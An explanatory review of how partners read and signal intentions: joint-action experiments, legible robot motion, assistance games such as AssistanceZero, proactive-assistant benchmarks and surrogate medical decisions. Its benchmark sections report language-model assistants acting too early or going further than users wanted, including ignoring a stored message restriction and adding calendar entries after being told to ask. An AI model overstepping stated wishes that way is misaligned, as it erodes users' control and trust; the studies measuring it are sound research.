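When two people carry a sofa, each can feel the other's force through it. In *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction* (2026), pairs reached for targets with no time limit while a virtual elastic band connected their hands. Within the first few trials, they were moving in step and pulled on each other very little. In a pole-balancing task reviewed by Vesper and colleagues, however, pairs increased the force between them, which let each partner feel the other better.

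A person's hand can reveal which way they intend to move even while they are holding it still. In *Communication and Inference of Intended Movement Direction during Human–Human Physical Interaction* (2017), the leader saw one of 12 directions and had to intend to move that way while keeping a shared handle in the middle of its range. The follower pushed the handle around and tried to work out the direction from the leader's resistance. With a little practice, pairs became quite good at this.

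The lead can also pass from one person to the other. *Computational joint action* (2024) analyzes a game in which two physically linked players each had to pass through a point of their own. When information about the partner was unreliable, each player steered through their own point and let the partner steer through the other, so they switched roles within a single movement.

### Moving so that a partner can read it

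A person can go further and change a movement to make it informative. *Human Sensorimotor Communication* (2013) distinguishes this from pointing or nodding, where the movement that communicates is separate from the one that performs the task. Someone who tilts a sofa early and slowly is communicating and moving the sofa with the same action.

Vesper and Richardson (2014), in *Strategic communication and behavioral coupling in asymmetric joint action*, had pairs tap a series of targets at the same time without talking. Only the leader knew which target came next. Leaders raised their hands higher than they needed to, by an amount that depended on the target's distance, so the arcs for near and far targets looked less alike. They did this only when the follower could see the whole movement, so the exaggeration can't simply have been a side effect of knowing the target. In a second experiment,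 observers found it easier to predict the target when leaders had adapted their movements this way.

The same thing happens with grasping. In *Kinematics fingerprints of leader and follower role-taking during cooperative joint actions*, Sacheli, Tidoni and colleagues (2013) asked pairs to grasp a bottle-shaped object at the same moment. The leader knew whether to grasp the narrow top or the wide bottom, and exaggerated wrist height and hand opening accordingly.

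Big movements take energy, and people seem to use them sparingly. *Understanding how movement signals shape early social coordination and learning* (Sacheli, Dockendorff and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a follow-up study, leaders adjusted how much they exaggerated their movements to how well the pair had been doing, and exaggerated less once it was no longer needed. People also choose signals that their partner can perceive. *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing* describes how duet pianists raised their fingers higher when they could hear less of each other. When people could only *hear* a partner arrive at a target, they made their own timing more regular.

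There are two conflicting ways to help a partner: do the expected thing very consistently, or depart from it in a way that shows what is coming. Senders in the Tacit Communication Game relied on the second. Sacheli and colleagues propose that adults use both with infants, the first when timing has to be exact and the second when the infant has to tell two possible actions apart. Adults do exaggerate when they teach infants, but nobody has yet tested whether they also do it to coordinate with them.

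### Predictable and legible robots

Roboticists have terms for this distinction. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call a movement *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. A movement is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. They showed that the two properties can conflict.

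Their model assumes that the observer expects efficiency. Every path has a cost, such as its length, and the most predictable path to a goal is the cheapest one. To infer an unknown goal, the observer asks how sensible the movement so far would be for each candidate, which is inverse planning. Let S be the starting point, Q the current position of the hand, C the cost of the path so far, and V(X, G) the lowest possible cost of getting from X to goal G. Then

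P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results have to be scaled to add up to 1. The fraction gets smaller the more of a detour the path would be if G were the goal. Legibility is the probability that the observer gives to the true goal G\*, averaged over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ P(G\* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

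The weight f(t) is larger early on, because near the end the goal is obvious anyway.

Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 5 cm to the left of center and one 5 cm to the right. Both are equally likely to be the target, the robot wants the right one, and each centimeter of travel adds a penalty of 1. The straight path to the right cup is 40.3 cm long. A bent path that first veers away from the left cup, to a point 10 cm forward and 5 cm to the right, and then goes straight ahead is 41.2 cm long.

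Both cups are equally far from the start, and the path so far is the same length whichever cup is the goal, so only the remaining distances affect the probability. When the hand has moved 10 cm forward on the straight path, it is 30.23 cm from the right cup and 30.64 cm from the left one. The difference is 0.41, which gives the right cup a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.41), or 0.60. At the same point on the bent path, the distances are 30 and 31.62 cm, and the probability is 0.84.

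| Distance forward | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 20 cm | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 30 cm | 0.96 | 0.98 |

With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the three rows, legibility is 0.72 for the straight path and 0.89 for the bent one. The bent path is less than a centimeter longer, but it lets an observer infer the goal much earlier.

If the hand first went 15 cm to the right instead of 5, the first probability would rise to 0.99. But the formula includes only the two cups as possible goals, and a person who sees the arm swing far out to the side may wonder whether the robot is reaching for a cup at all. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far a path could stray from the expected one. Exaggeration within this limit made the robot's goal easier for people to recognize, but beyond it they found the movement confusing and became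 less confident about the goal.

The formula also assumes that the observer sees everything. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa drop this assumption in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, because a bend that is obvious from the front may be nearly invisible from the side.

### Making tea with a robot

Watching a robot is easier than working with one, so Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several colored cups, and the participant had to work out which one and gather the matching ingredients. Everyone worked with three kinds of movement:

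- *Functional* movement only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. The planner found a path partly by random search.
- *Predictable* movement went to the cup efficiently.
- *Legible* movement exaggerated the direction early on.

All the movements took the same amount of time. The main test was an order where the two possible cups were far from the robot and close together. Participants recognized the right cup 33% sooner with legible movement than with predictable movement, and 17 of the 18 recognized it sooner. When the cups stood far apart, legible movement made no difference, because the efficient path was already clear enough.

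Functional movement did worst by a wide margin, but the comparison is a little unfair because the researchers generated several functional paths and chose the least legible. They wanted to see what happens when such a planner misleads people by accident.

The time saved did not clearly shorten the whole job. Total time was shorter with legible than with predictable movement for 15 people, but the average difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Some participants guessed the cup early and then looked back at the robot to make sure. They could read the robot's movement but didn't yet rely on it, and one short session may not be enough to build that reliance.

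Participants also tended to rate the legible movement as more predictable than the efficient one, the opposite of what the definitions imply. Some remembered the efficient arm as starting towards the wrong cup. In an online follow-up, 16 other people, who didn't have to guess a cup, thought about how they expected the arm to move and then compared videos. They chose the efficient movement about 70% of the time. People seem to mistake movement that is easy to work with for movement they expected, which is a good reason not to measure predictability by asking a robot's partner afterwards.

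People could read the robot's movements in this experiment, but the robot did not respond to them at all. Its cups and movements were fixed in advance so that everyone would face the same situations.

Newer robots often learn their movements from demonstrations. A *diffusion policy* is a neural network that starts with random noise and turns it step by step into a movement like those it has learned from. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticizes an earlier system of this kind, Legibility Diffuser, because somebody has to set the amount of exaggeration by hand and the system doesn't consider how ambiguous the scene is. According to *Through the Clutter* (2024), Legibility Diffuser's developers compared it with other planners by a legibility score, on a table with two evenly spaced objects. Such a score is weak evidence because the formula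 can reward swerves that confuse people.

Sometimes no movement will settle the matter, for instance if two cups are touching. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that the robot then openly give way or ask.

### Handing something over

During a handover, both people briefly hold the object before the giver lets go. In 2012 Wesley Chan and colleagues measured the grip of pairs passing weighted objects and found that both partners adjusted their grip as the weight shifted between them. The giver seemed to be responsible for not dropping the object, and the receiver for making the transfer efficient. A robot that opens its hand after a fixed delay can't do the giver's part, because the right moment to let go depends on how much weight the receiver has taken.

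Before that, the two have to agree on a place and a time, and gaze can help. In 2014, AJung Moon and colleagues had a robot hand water bottles to 102 people. When the robot turned its head towards the place where the handover would happen, people reached for the bottle earlier than when it did not.

A robot can also use a person's gaze to infer what they want. Chien-Ming Huang and Bilge Mutlu built a robot that served ingredients for drinks and tracked the customer's eyes to predict the next request. In their 2016 experiment, it was 2.5 seconds faster on average than a robot that waited to be told. This works when people look mostly at what they are about to choose. If someone stared at the strawberries because they looked moldy, the robot would wrongly predict a request for strawberries.

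Giving a robot more human cues is not necessarily better. Marwen Belkaid and colleagues reported in 2021 that people playing a strategic game against the humanoid robot iCub took longer to decide when it had just looked them in the eye than when it had looked away. Moon's robot showed people where to put their hands, whereas eye contact in the game gave the players no information they needed but apparently still took up some of their attention.

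People can also read intentions into a robot that has none to express. Several tea makers took the functional planner's random search for a personality. One thought the robot was playing on purpose, and another felt tricked. People tend to interpret a robot's cue as they would a similar human one, and their interpretation will often be wrong if nothing in the robot corresponds to it.

### Can a general model see where someone is looking?

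Huang and Mutlu's robot was built for one task, but a household robot would have to interpret people's gaze and hand movements in any situation. *Vision-language models*, which are language models that also accept images, are the obvious candidates for this.

In 2025, Zory Zhang and colleagues showed 111 models photographs of people looking at something and asked what each person was looking at. They asked 65 human participants the same kind of question. The humans were almost always right, while 94 of the models did no better than guessing. The five models that the researchers examined more closely did better than chance, and their accuracy fell as the pictures became harder, so they were using some information in the images.

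Newer models may well do better, and a still photograph leaves out the head and eye movements that a robot's camera would record. But the task is much easier than acting on a glance while lifting something with another person. Controlled comparisons with people are harder to find for pointing and posture, and for learned robot policies. The recent work on legible policies is about people reading a robot's movements, rather than the reverse.

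### Falling into step

In *Socializing Sensorimotor Contingencies*, Lübbert, Göschl and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers have overrated how much partners rely on inferring things about each other, as everything so far has assumed they do. They think acting together rests largely on *coupling*: each person's movements continuously affect the other's, and the two settle into shared rhythms and patterns without forming theories about each other's minds. Even joint attention may need only an exchange of looks that keeps both people engaged with the same object.

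In one experiment they review, pairs of people sat opposite each other and moved an index finger up and down, without being asked to coordinate. As soon as they opened their eyes, their movements synchronized, and after they closed their eyes again, they kept moving at similar speeds. There was no goal to infer and nothing to gain from synchronizing.

In *Perceptual crossing*, two people in separate places each move an invisible avatar along a virtual line and feel a vibration whenever it meets something. Each avatar can meet three things: a fixed object, the partner's avatar, and a "shadow" that copies the partner's movements but gives the partner no vibration when touched. Each contact feels the same, yet players reliably find each other. When the two avatars meet, both players feel it and can turn back, so they keep meeting. A player who turns back to the shadow gets no such response,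 because the partner felt nothing and moves on. Much of the players' success therefore comes from how they interact, and neither needs to work out what they touched.

Robots can also use coupling. Lübbert and colleagues describe a robot that feeds the motion in its camera image to a set of artificial oscillators, which adjust to the rhythm of that motion and drive the robot's arm. The robot can mirror a person's gestures with millisecond precision, without a plan or a description of the gesture.

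People can also coordinate without the channel that coupling needs. Vesper and colleagues review an experiment in which two people who could neither see nor hear each other jumped forward over different distances and had to land at the same time. Knowing how far the partner had to jump was enough for them to predict the partner's timing and adjust their own.

The tapping leaders' behavior is also hard to explain by coupling alone. They varied the height of their movements according to where the next target was, which the follower didn't know, so this variation could not have come from the follower's rhythm. But pairs with a full view of each other also tapped together more closely and more steadily, as the coupling view predicts. Vesper and Richardson conclude that both accounts are necessary, and Lübbert and colleagues also leave room for predictions based on a model of the partner. Two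 people carrying a sofa might fall into step through coupling, but the man in front can't learn from a shared rhythm which room the sofa is for.

In one of Lübbert and colleagues' own examples, a robot and a person each held one end of a plank and had to keep a ball from rolling off. The robot first learned how tilting its own end moved the ball. It then worked with the person, using a statistical model to allow for uncertainty about what the person would do. The robot could cooperate without working out what the person wanted, because both had the same goal. If the person had decided to tip the ball into a bucket, the robot would presumably have kept trying to hold it on the plank.

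## Helping someone who has not asked

The robot holding the plank had the same goal as its partner from the start. Someone who helps without being asked usually has to work out the other person's goal first, and children begin to do this before they can say much.

Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested 24 infants aged 18 months with an adult they had just met. The adult ran into ten problems of four kinds. Each problem also had a control version, in which much the same thing happened but he didn't need help:

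| Kind of problem | The adult needs help | The adult doesn't need help |
|---|---|---|
| Out of reach | He drops a marker by accident and reaches for it in vain | He throws the marker down on purpose |
| Obstacle | He wants to put magazines into a cabinet but bumps into its closed doors | He bumps into the doors while lifting the magazines on top |
| Wrong result | A book slips off the stack he is building | He puts the book next to the stack |
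| Wrong means | He tries to grab a spoon through a small hole, unaware of a flap in the side of the box | He throws the spoon into the box on purpose |

A child who just likes opening doors or picking things up would do so in both versions. In six of the ten tasks, including at least one of each kind, the infants gave the helpful response significantly more often when the adult needed it. Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once. With only 12 infants in each version of a task, the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences in the other four.

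For the first ten seconds, the adult looked only at the object. He then looked back and forth between the object and the child, and after 20 seconds he said something like "My marker!" But 84% of the helping happened in the first ten seconds, so the infants mostly helped before he looked at them. The infants got no reward or praise for helping.

Three young chimpanzees also helped, but only when a person was reaching for something. With 13 opportunities in each version, they fetched the object 5, 10 and 9 times when the person needed it, and 0, 3 and 0 times when she didn't. They did not reliably help with the other three kinds of problem, even in a follow-up that made the problem more obvious. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes a goal easy to recognize.

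These chimpanzees had grown up with people, and a caretaker they knew well tested them. But Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) found that semi-free-ranging chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar person as much as infants did, whether or not they got a reward. Chimpanzees seem willing to help, so when they fail to, it may be more because they don't see what somebody needs.

### Working backwards from actions to a goal

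Inverse planning works for a person's actions as well as for a robot's reach towards a cup. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people expect others to plan approximately rationally, given what they believe about the world. If *g* is a possible goal and a₁ to aₙ are the steps observed so far, Bayes' rule then gives

P(g | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | g) × … × P(aₙ | g)

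Suppose Ana comes into the kitchen, and Ben thinks she is equally likely to want tea or to want to feed the cat. He expects her to take each step towards the kettle with probability 0.8 if she wants tea and 0.3 if she wants to feed the cat. The probability of three such steps is then 0.8³ = 0.512 if she wants tea and 0.3³ = 0.027 if she wants to feed the cat. After seeing them, Ben should put the probability that she wants tea at 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.027), or about 95%.

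Ben's figures come from his idea of how Ana plans, and that idea can be wrong. She may always walk past the kettle to check the window, whatever she came for. If the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the same three steps make tea only 63% likely, so Ben is far too confident.

Ben's estimate is even further off when his list leaves out a possible goal. Suppose Ana is as likely to want to water the plant beside the kettle as to want tea, and that if she wanted to water it, she would take each step with probability 0.9. After three steps, the correct probability for tea is about 40%, but Ben, who hasn't thought of the plant, still puts it at 95%. After ten steps, the correct probability falls to 24%, while his estimate rises above 99.9%.

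An observer can also use the same method to infer what a helper is trying to do. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) models how people judge whether one agent is helping another up a hill or getting in the way. Ana needs to make this kind of judgment if she is to step aside when Ben reaches for the kettle.

### Helping without knowing the goal

Ben can't decide what to do from a probability alone, even if it is correct. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, proposed a model of this problem that researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. A person and a helper act in the same world and get the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the person knows.

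Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the quantity that both players want to maximize as

J = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) × R(sₜ, hₜ, rₜ; θ) ]

Here θ is the goal, sₜ is the situation at time *t*, hₜ and rₜ are the actions of the human and the helper, and R is the reward they share. The discount γ can make later rewards count for less, the sum runs over all time steps, and E is the average over possible goals and chance events. The human can base her actions on θ, but the helper can use only what it has seen so far.

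In the kitchen, suppose fetching the right thing for Ana earns 10 points, fetching the wrong thing loses 10, and asking a question loses 2 because it interrupts her. If Ben thinks there is a probability *p* that she wants tea, fetching the tea earns 20*p* − 10 points on average. Asking and then fetching the right thing always earns 8.

| Steps Ben has seen | Probability of tea | Value of fetching tea | Value of asking |
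|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 9.0 | 8 |

After Ana's first two steps, Ben could also wait for a third. About three times in four, she will step towards the kettle again, and fetching tea will then be worth 9. If she doesn't, he can still ask. Waiting is worth about 8.7 on average, so it is better than asking at once if the delay reduces this value by less than 0.7. A helper who was certain of the goal would gain nothing from watching or asking.

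Ben could copy Ana instead, but this would often work badly. He would walk to the kettle too and get in her way, when he could have been fetching a cup. If he simply obeyed her, he would do nothing until she spoke and then do exactly what she said, even if she asked for milk that had gone sour. In an assistance game, Ben treats her request as strong evidence of what she wants, but he can still tell her about the milk. This freedom is risky because a helper with the wrong list of goals may explain away an instruction that the person meant literally.

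The person being helped can sometimes do better by teaching the helper. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as if one were alone is not generally the best strategy for a person whose helper is trying to learn. For example, Ana might take out the teapot first, even if the cup is closer, because only the teapot rules out the cat. Leaders in the tapping experiments similarly exaggerated their movements for a follower.

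### Clues in the state of a room

A helper may have evidence of what a person wants before seeing them do anything. Shah and colleagues point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that people have usually already arranged a room to suit themselves. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, infers which preferences would have led people to leave the room as it is.

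Suppose a robot finds an intact vase in a narrow passage that people have walked through 30 times. If people who don't care about the vase knock it over on 10% of their walks, the chance that it would still be standing is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If people who care about it never knock it over, a robot that was initially 50% sure that they care should now be about 96% sure. The robot can learn almost nothing from a carpet in the same passage, because the carpet would look the same whether or not people minded walking on it.

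A robot could also protect the vase by following the rule "change as little as possible". But the state of a room can also reveal things people want done, and a robot with that rule would never do them. If half of the dirty plates are in the dishwasher, someone probably wants the rest in there too.

The original algorithm has to evaluate every past that could have led to the present, which is feasible only in very small worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) used learned models to work backwards in time. Their program reproduced a particular skill of a simulated body from a single snapshot. But the snapshot came from a program that performed the skill as well as possible. People leave rooms in a hurry or halfway through a job, so a towel on the floor is weak evidence that anyone wants it there. Rooms also show people's lasting tastes,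 which matter more for predicting choices than for helping with a task in progress.

### From setting tables to building houses

In 2021, Xavier Puig and colleagues introduced *Watch-And-Help*, an early test of such helpers in a simulated home. The helper watched one demonstration of a household task, then helped a character called Alice do it. People could also control Alice, but everything remained virtual, as *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) notes.

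The demonstration gave the helper a complete example to learn from. *NOPA* (2023) introduced an online version, in which the helper has to infer the goal while Alice is already pursuing it. The goals come from five types of chore, such as setting a table or stocking a fridge. Even a helper that recognizes the chore may not know which objects Alice needs, how many of them, or where they belong. Researchers still use this test, for example in *MindZero* (2026).

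Laidlaw and colleagues tried a much larger problem, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In their version of *Minecraft*, a video game about building with cubes, a person sees a transparent blueprint of a house, but the assistant doesn't. Both players gain a point whenever either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed here. The assistant's first attempts at placing blocks were mostly wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Even with several improvements, it built only 7% of the average house. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. Its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and it rates possible actions and situations. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate sequences of actions, and the network then learns to choose the actions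 the search found best. Working with the same simulated builder, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house.

The simulated builder has to behave like a person, or the assistant will learn to help somebody who doesn't exist. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared several builders with them:

| Builder, working alone | Finished after 5 minutes | Finished after 20 minutes |
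|---|---|---|
| People | 42% | 95% |
| Trained only to build well | 97% | 100% |
| Imitates people | 17% | 71% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 44% | 91% |

The builder in the second row (a version of AlphaZero) was also very bad at predicting people's actions. Using it to predict them means assuming that people plan much better than they do, which is another form of Ben's mistake with the window. The imitator predicted people well but fell behind, apparently because its small errors added up. The researchers chose the last builder to train their final assistant.

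They compared this assistant with two others. One worked like autocomplete and did what the person would probably do next. The other started from the first and then learned to imitate an expert human helper. Sixteen people also built the same house alone and with each of three assistants, without knowing which was which, and rated how helpful each assistant was from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Actions by a simulated builder | Share built by assistant | Rating by people |
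|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | | |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% | |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | | | 4.0 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

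The imitator may have done worse than it could have, because it learned from only nine sessions with an expert, while AssistanceZero could practice with the simulated builder without such a limit. The test houses were new to the assistant, but they came from the same collection as the training houses, so the experiment doesn't show what the assistant would do if someone built something different, such as a bridge.

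AssistanceZero also learned only the helper's role, because the simulated builder's strategy stayed fixed during training and never adapted to what the assistant had learned to interpret. The 16 participants could adapt, for example by breaking a block early to signal something to the assistant, but it is unclear whether any of them did so deliberately.

### Language models that act first

A language-model assistant with access to someone's email and calendar has to consider far more possible goals than a builder does. Recent tests measure whether such assistants can tell when to step in.

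Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, created 400 scenarios from the lives of 50 fictional people. At some point in each, a problem or an opportunity comes up, but nobody asks for help. A model sees the events so far, may look through files and messages, and then either does nothing, points something out, prepares something or acts. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models. Here are the results for six of the models, in percent of each model's responses:

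| Model | Did nothing | Wrongly did nothing | Too early | Went too far | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1 | 7.4 | 10.5 | 7.0 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 69.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 21.4 | 14.6 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 0.1 | 27.6 | 19.3 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 19.8 | 55.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 1.5 | 27.8 | 17.3 | 30.4 |

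Across all ten models, 27% of responses came too early, went too far or both, while only 3% were cases where the model did nothing when it should have helped. The two best models held back most often, and they were right to do so at least three quarters of the time. Where Pei and colleagues could compare the two Gemini models directly, 3.1 Pro intervened much more often than 3.8 Flash. As a result, it gained 6 points from accepted interventions but lost 21 points at moments when it should have kept quiet.

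Annotators also accepted a response more often when the model had read a relevant file or record before pointing something out (59% of the time, compared with 41% otherwise). But models don't always use the relevant facts they find. In one scenario, a stored note limited a message to the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent just those two words, while Claude Opus 5.5 found the restriction but still added a name, a place and a request.

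The researchers chose the test moments, and the balance of errors depends on how many of them were too early for help. The annotators were not the people being helped, and each response got only one verdict.

Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAgentBench*, used real behavior instead, from more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students. An assistant has to predict when someone is about to turn to an AI tool. People did this in bursts, with long gaps between them. Tang and colleagues measured the unevenness of the gaps as

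B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

where μ is the average gap and σ is the standard deviation. Perfectly regular timing gives −1. People scored 0.787, which means that the standard deviation was about eight times the average. When a language model decided at the same candidate moments whether to interact, the score was only 0.166, so its timing was much more even than people's. Still, turning to an AI tool isn't the same as wanting it to speak up first.

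*PRISM* (2026) reports that more than half of the offers of help from several older assistants were false alarms. Its system separately estimates whether the person needs help and whether they would accept it, and cut the false-alarm rate from 50% to 23%.

Models can miss needs as well. *ProactBench* (2026) tested 16 models on three kinds of unstated need in conversation, and for one kind, no model succeeded more than 37% of the time. It attributes this to the models' default behavior rather than a lack of ability.

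### When help is unwelcome

A helper can be right about a person's goal and still annoy them. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), ten people played a game with an assistant that commented on their moves, and four of them complained about the interruptions. They rarely objected to the advice itself, and several liked it when they had asked for it.

Unrequested help can sometimes defeat the purpose of an activity. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) describes an old dilemma in teaching. Students often don't ask for help when they need it, but help that comes before they have struggled with a problem can take away the chance to learn from it. A tutor who assumes that the goal is a solved equation overlooks the student's real goal, which is to learn. AssistanceZero has the same limitation. A correct block is worth one point no matter who places it, so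 the program can't represent somebody who enjoys building.

Defenders of assistance games can reply that a wish to be left alone is part of the person's goal, so a helper that is unsure about this wish should hold back or ask, just as Ben should when he is unsure about the tea. The idea is older than assistance games. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) traces it to a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz, in which an assistant weighs the benefit of acting against the disruption it would cause. Some companion apps do nearly the opposite. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes one, Miru, that sends a greeting when a message goes unanswered, although the person may just as well be busy.

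The reply is reasonable, and the results for the two most restrained models support it, but uncertainty prevents only the mistakes that the helper has considered. Ben was never unsure about the plant because he hadn't thought of it. Questions also interrupt people, and an assistant that checks every guess would annoy the same players who disliked the unrequested advice. An assistant can also be too cautious. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) found that video assistants trained to speak up on their own made fewer unnecessary comments than ordinary models, but sometimes stayed silent when they should have spoken.

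A helper can often avoid choosing between interrupting and doing nothing by working in the background and showing the result later. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people about such cases. Participants accepted correct help that competed with what they were doing in only 26.7% of responses, but accepted work done overnight in 97.8%, even if it needed correcting in the morning. When immediate help would have required only ten minutes of review and delayed nothing else, they still preferred to have it later in 64.4% of responses. Participants judged written scenarios, so they were never interrupted or left with a faulty draft.

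Current agents are not good at helping someone who has not asked. Oh and colleagues ran nine language models through simulated weeks in which the agent had to decide when to work and whether to prepare something, suggest it or carry it out. The best model, Claude Opus 5, put urgent work first and postponed the rest correctly 51.7% of the time, and no other model reached 20%. It went as far as the user wanted, and no further, in 52.4% of cases. The main tests ran without extended reasoning. More reasoning improved the quality of GPT-5.6 Sol's work but hardly affected how well it respected the user's wishes.

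Overstepping also affects whether people rely on the helper afterwards. In one scenario, a user tells an agent always to ask before adding study sessions to the calendar. The agent asks the first time, but later adds a correct and harmless session without asking. Across such scenarios, participants' trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped respecting the user's wishes, and rose by only 1.27 when it started again. After one lapse between two good actions, average trust was 3.43, down from 4.43 at the start, even though people rated the last action as entirely appropriate. This user had stated her wish, so people may well be more forgiving of a helper that guesses wrong about an unstated one.

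## Predicting what a partner or relative would choose

Someone who sees Ana walk towards the kettle can work out what she wants, but sometimes there is no behaviour to observe. A daughter whose father lies unconscious in intensive care may have to tell the doctors whether he would want to stay on a ventilator, using only what she already knows about him. People face the same problem, with much less at stake, when they buy a present or order dinner for a partner who is late.

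The person who decides for such a patient is a *surrogate*. Under the usual standard, *substituted judgment*, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates can do this. Nobody can ask unconscious patients what they want, so the studies used hypothetical scenarios. Patients said whether they would want, for example, a ventilator after a severe stroke, and their surrogates independently predicted the answers. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, by the same three researchers, the studies covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 predictions.

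The surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* notes that surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and that earlier conversations about treatment made no significant difference. But the evidence on conversations is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs that linked earlier discussion to a 29% increase in accuracy, while *I Wish I Knew* concludes that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

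### What 68% is worth

If 80% of patients want a certain treatment, a surrogate who knows nothing about the patient has an 80% chance of being right by saying yes. Surrogates who said yes for a random 80% of patients would be right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The review's average is also 68%, but the match is a coincidence, since the review pools 151 scenarios with different shares of patients wanting treatment. Still, a score of 68% doesn't by itself show that surrogates know anything about their particular relative.

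Researchers often correct for this with *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often the pairs would agree if patients and surrogates each said yes as often as they did but answered independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than expected by chance.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* shows how much difference the correction can make. It compared 200 patients with their surrogates on four choices, two of which involved joining a trial. In an *adaptive* trial, the chance of getting each treatment changes as results come in. The third column and the two middle kappas below were calculated from the paper's counts.

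| Choice | Surrogates correct | Giving everyone the most popular answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| Clot removal or the drug | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| Standard trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| Adaptive trial or the drug | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

Surrogates were right 76.5% of the time on average, but always guessing the most popular answer would have been more accurate on every choice. The comparison is a little unfair to the surrogates, because they didn't know how other patients had answered. Few people could guess without a survey that a small majority would join an adaptive trial. But the surrogates also did badly at spotting exceptions. Five of the 200 patients would have refused the clot-dissolving drug, and only one of their surrogates predicted this. Four other surrogates wrongly predicted a refusal.

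### Where a correct guess comes from

A woman who correctly predicts that her husband will like a film may know that most people like it. She may like it herself and assume that he will too, which psychologists call *projection*. Or she may know something about *him*. All three lead to the same correct answer, so a researcher has to compare her score with the score each would produce alone.

Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2010), in *Older but not wiser*, tested 38 younger couples, who had been together for about two years on average, and 20 older couples, who had been together for almost 41 years. Each partner rated 118 dishes, films and kitchen designs from 1 ("don't like it at all") to 4, then predicted the other's ratings. The items were somewhat unusual, so that partners couldn't just recall an earlier opinion.

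| Way of predicting a partner's rating | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Guess at random | 25% |
| Give one's own rating | 34.5% |
| Give the most popular rating | 39.9% |
| What partners actually predicted | 40.2% |
| Ask the person again after 6–8 weeks | 53.1% |

As the last row shows, people gave only about half of the items the same rating twice. Nobody could therefore have scored 100%, and some of the partners' mistakes were about tastes the other person didn't firmly hold.

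Overall, the couples did no better than a stranger who knew the most popular answers would have. But they apparently knew things about their partners that made up for a poor idea of what people in general like. The younger participants predicted their partners' ratings correctly 42.2% of the time, but when they later predicted the ratings of an average person of their partner's age and sex, they named the most popular rating for only 33.4% of the items.

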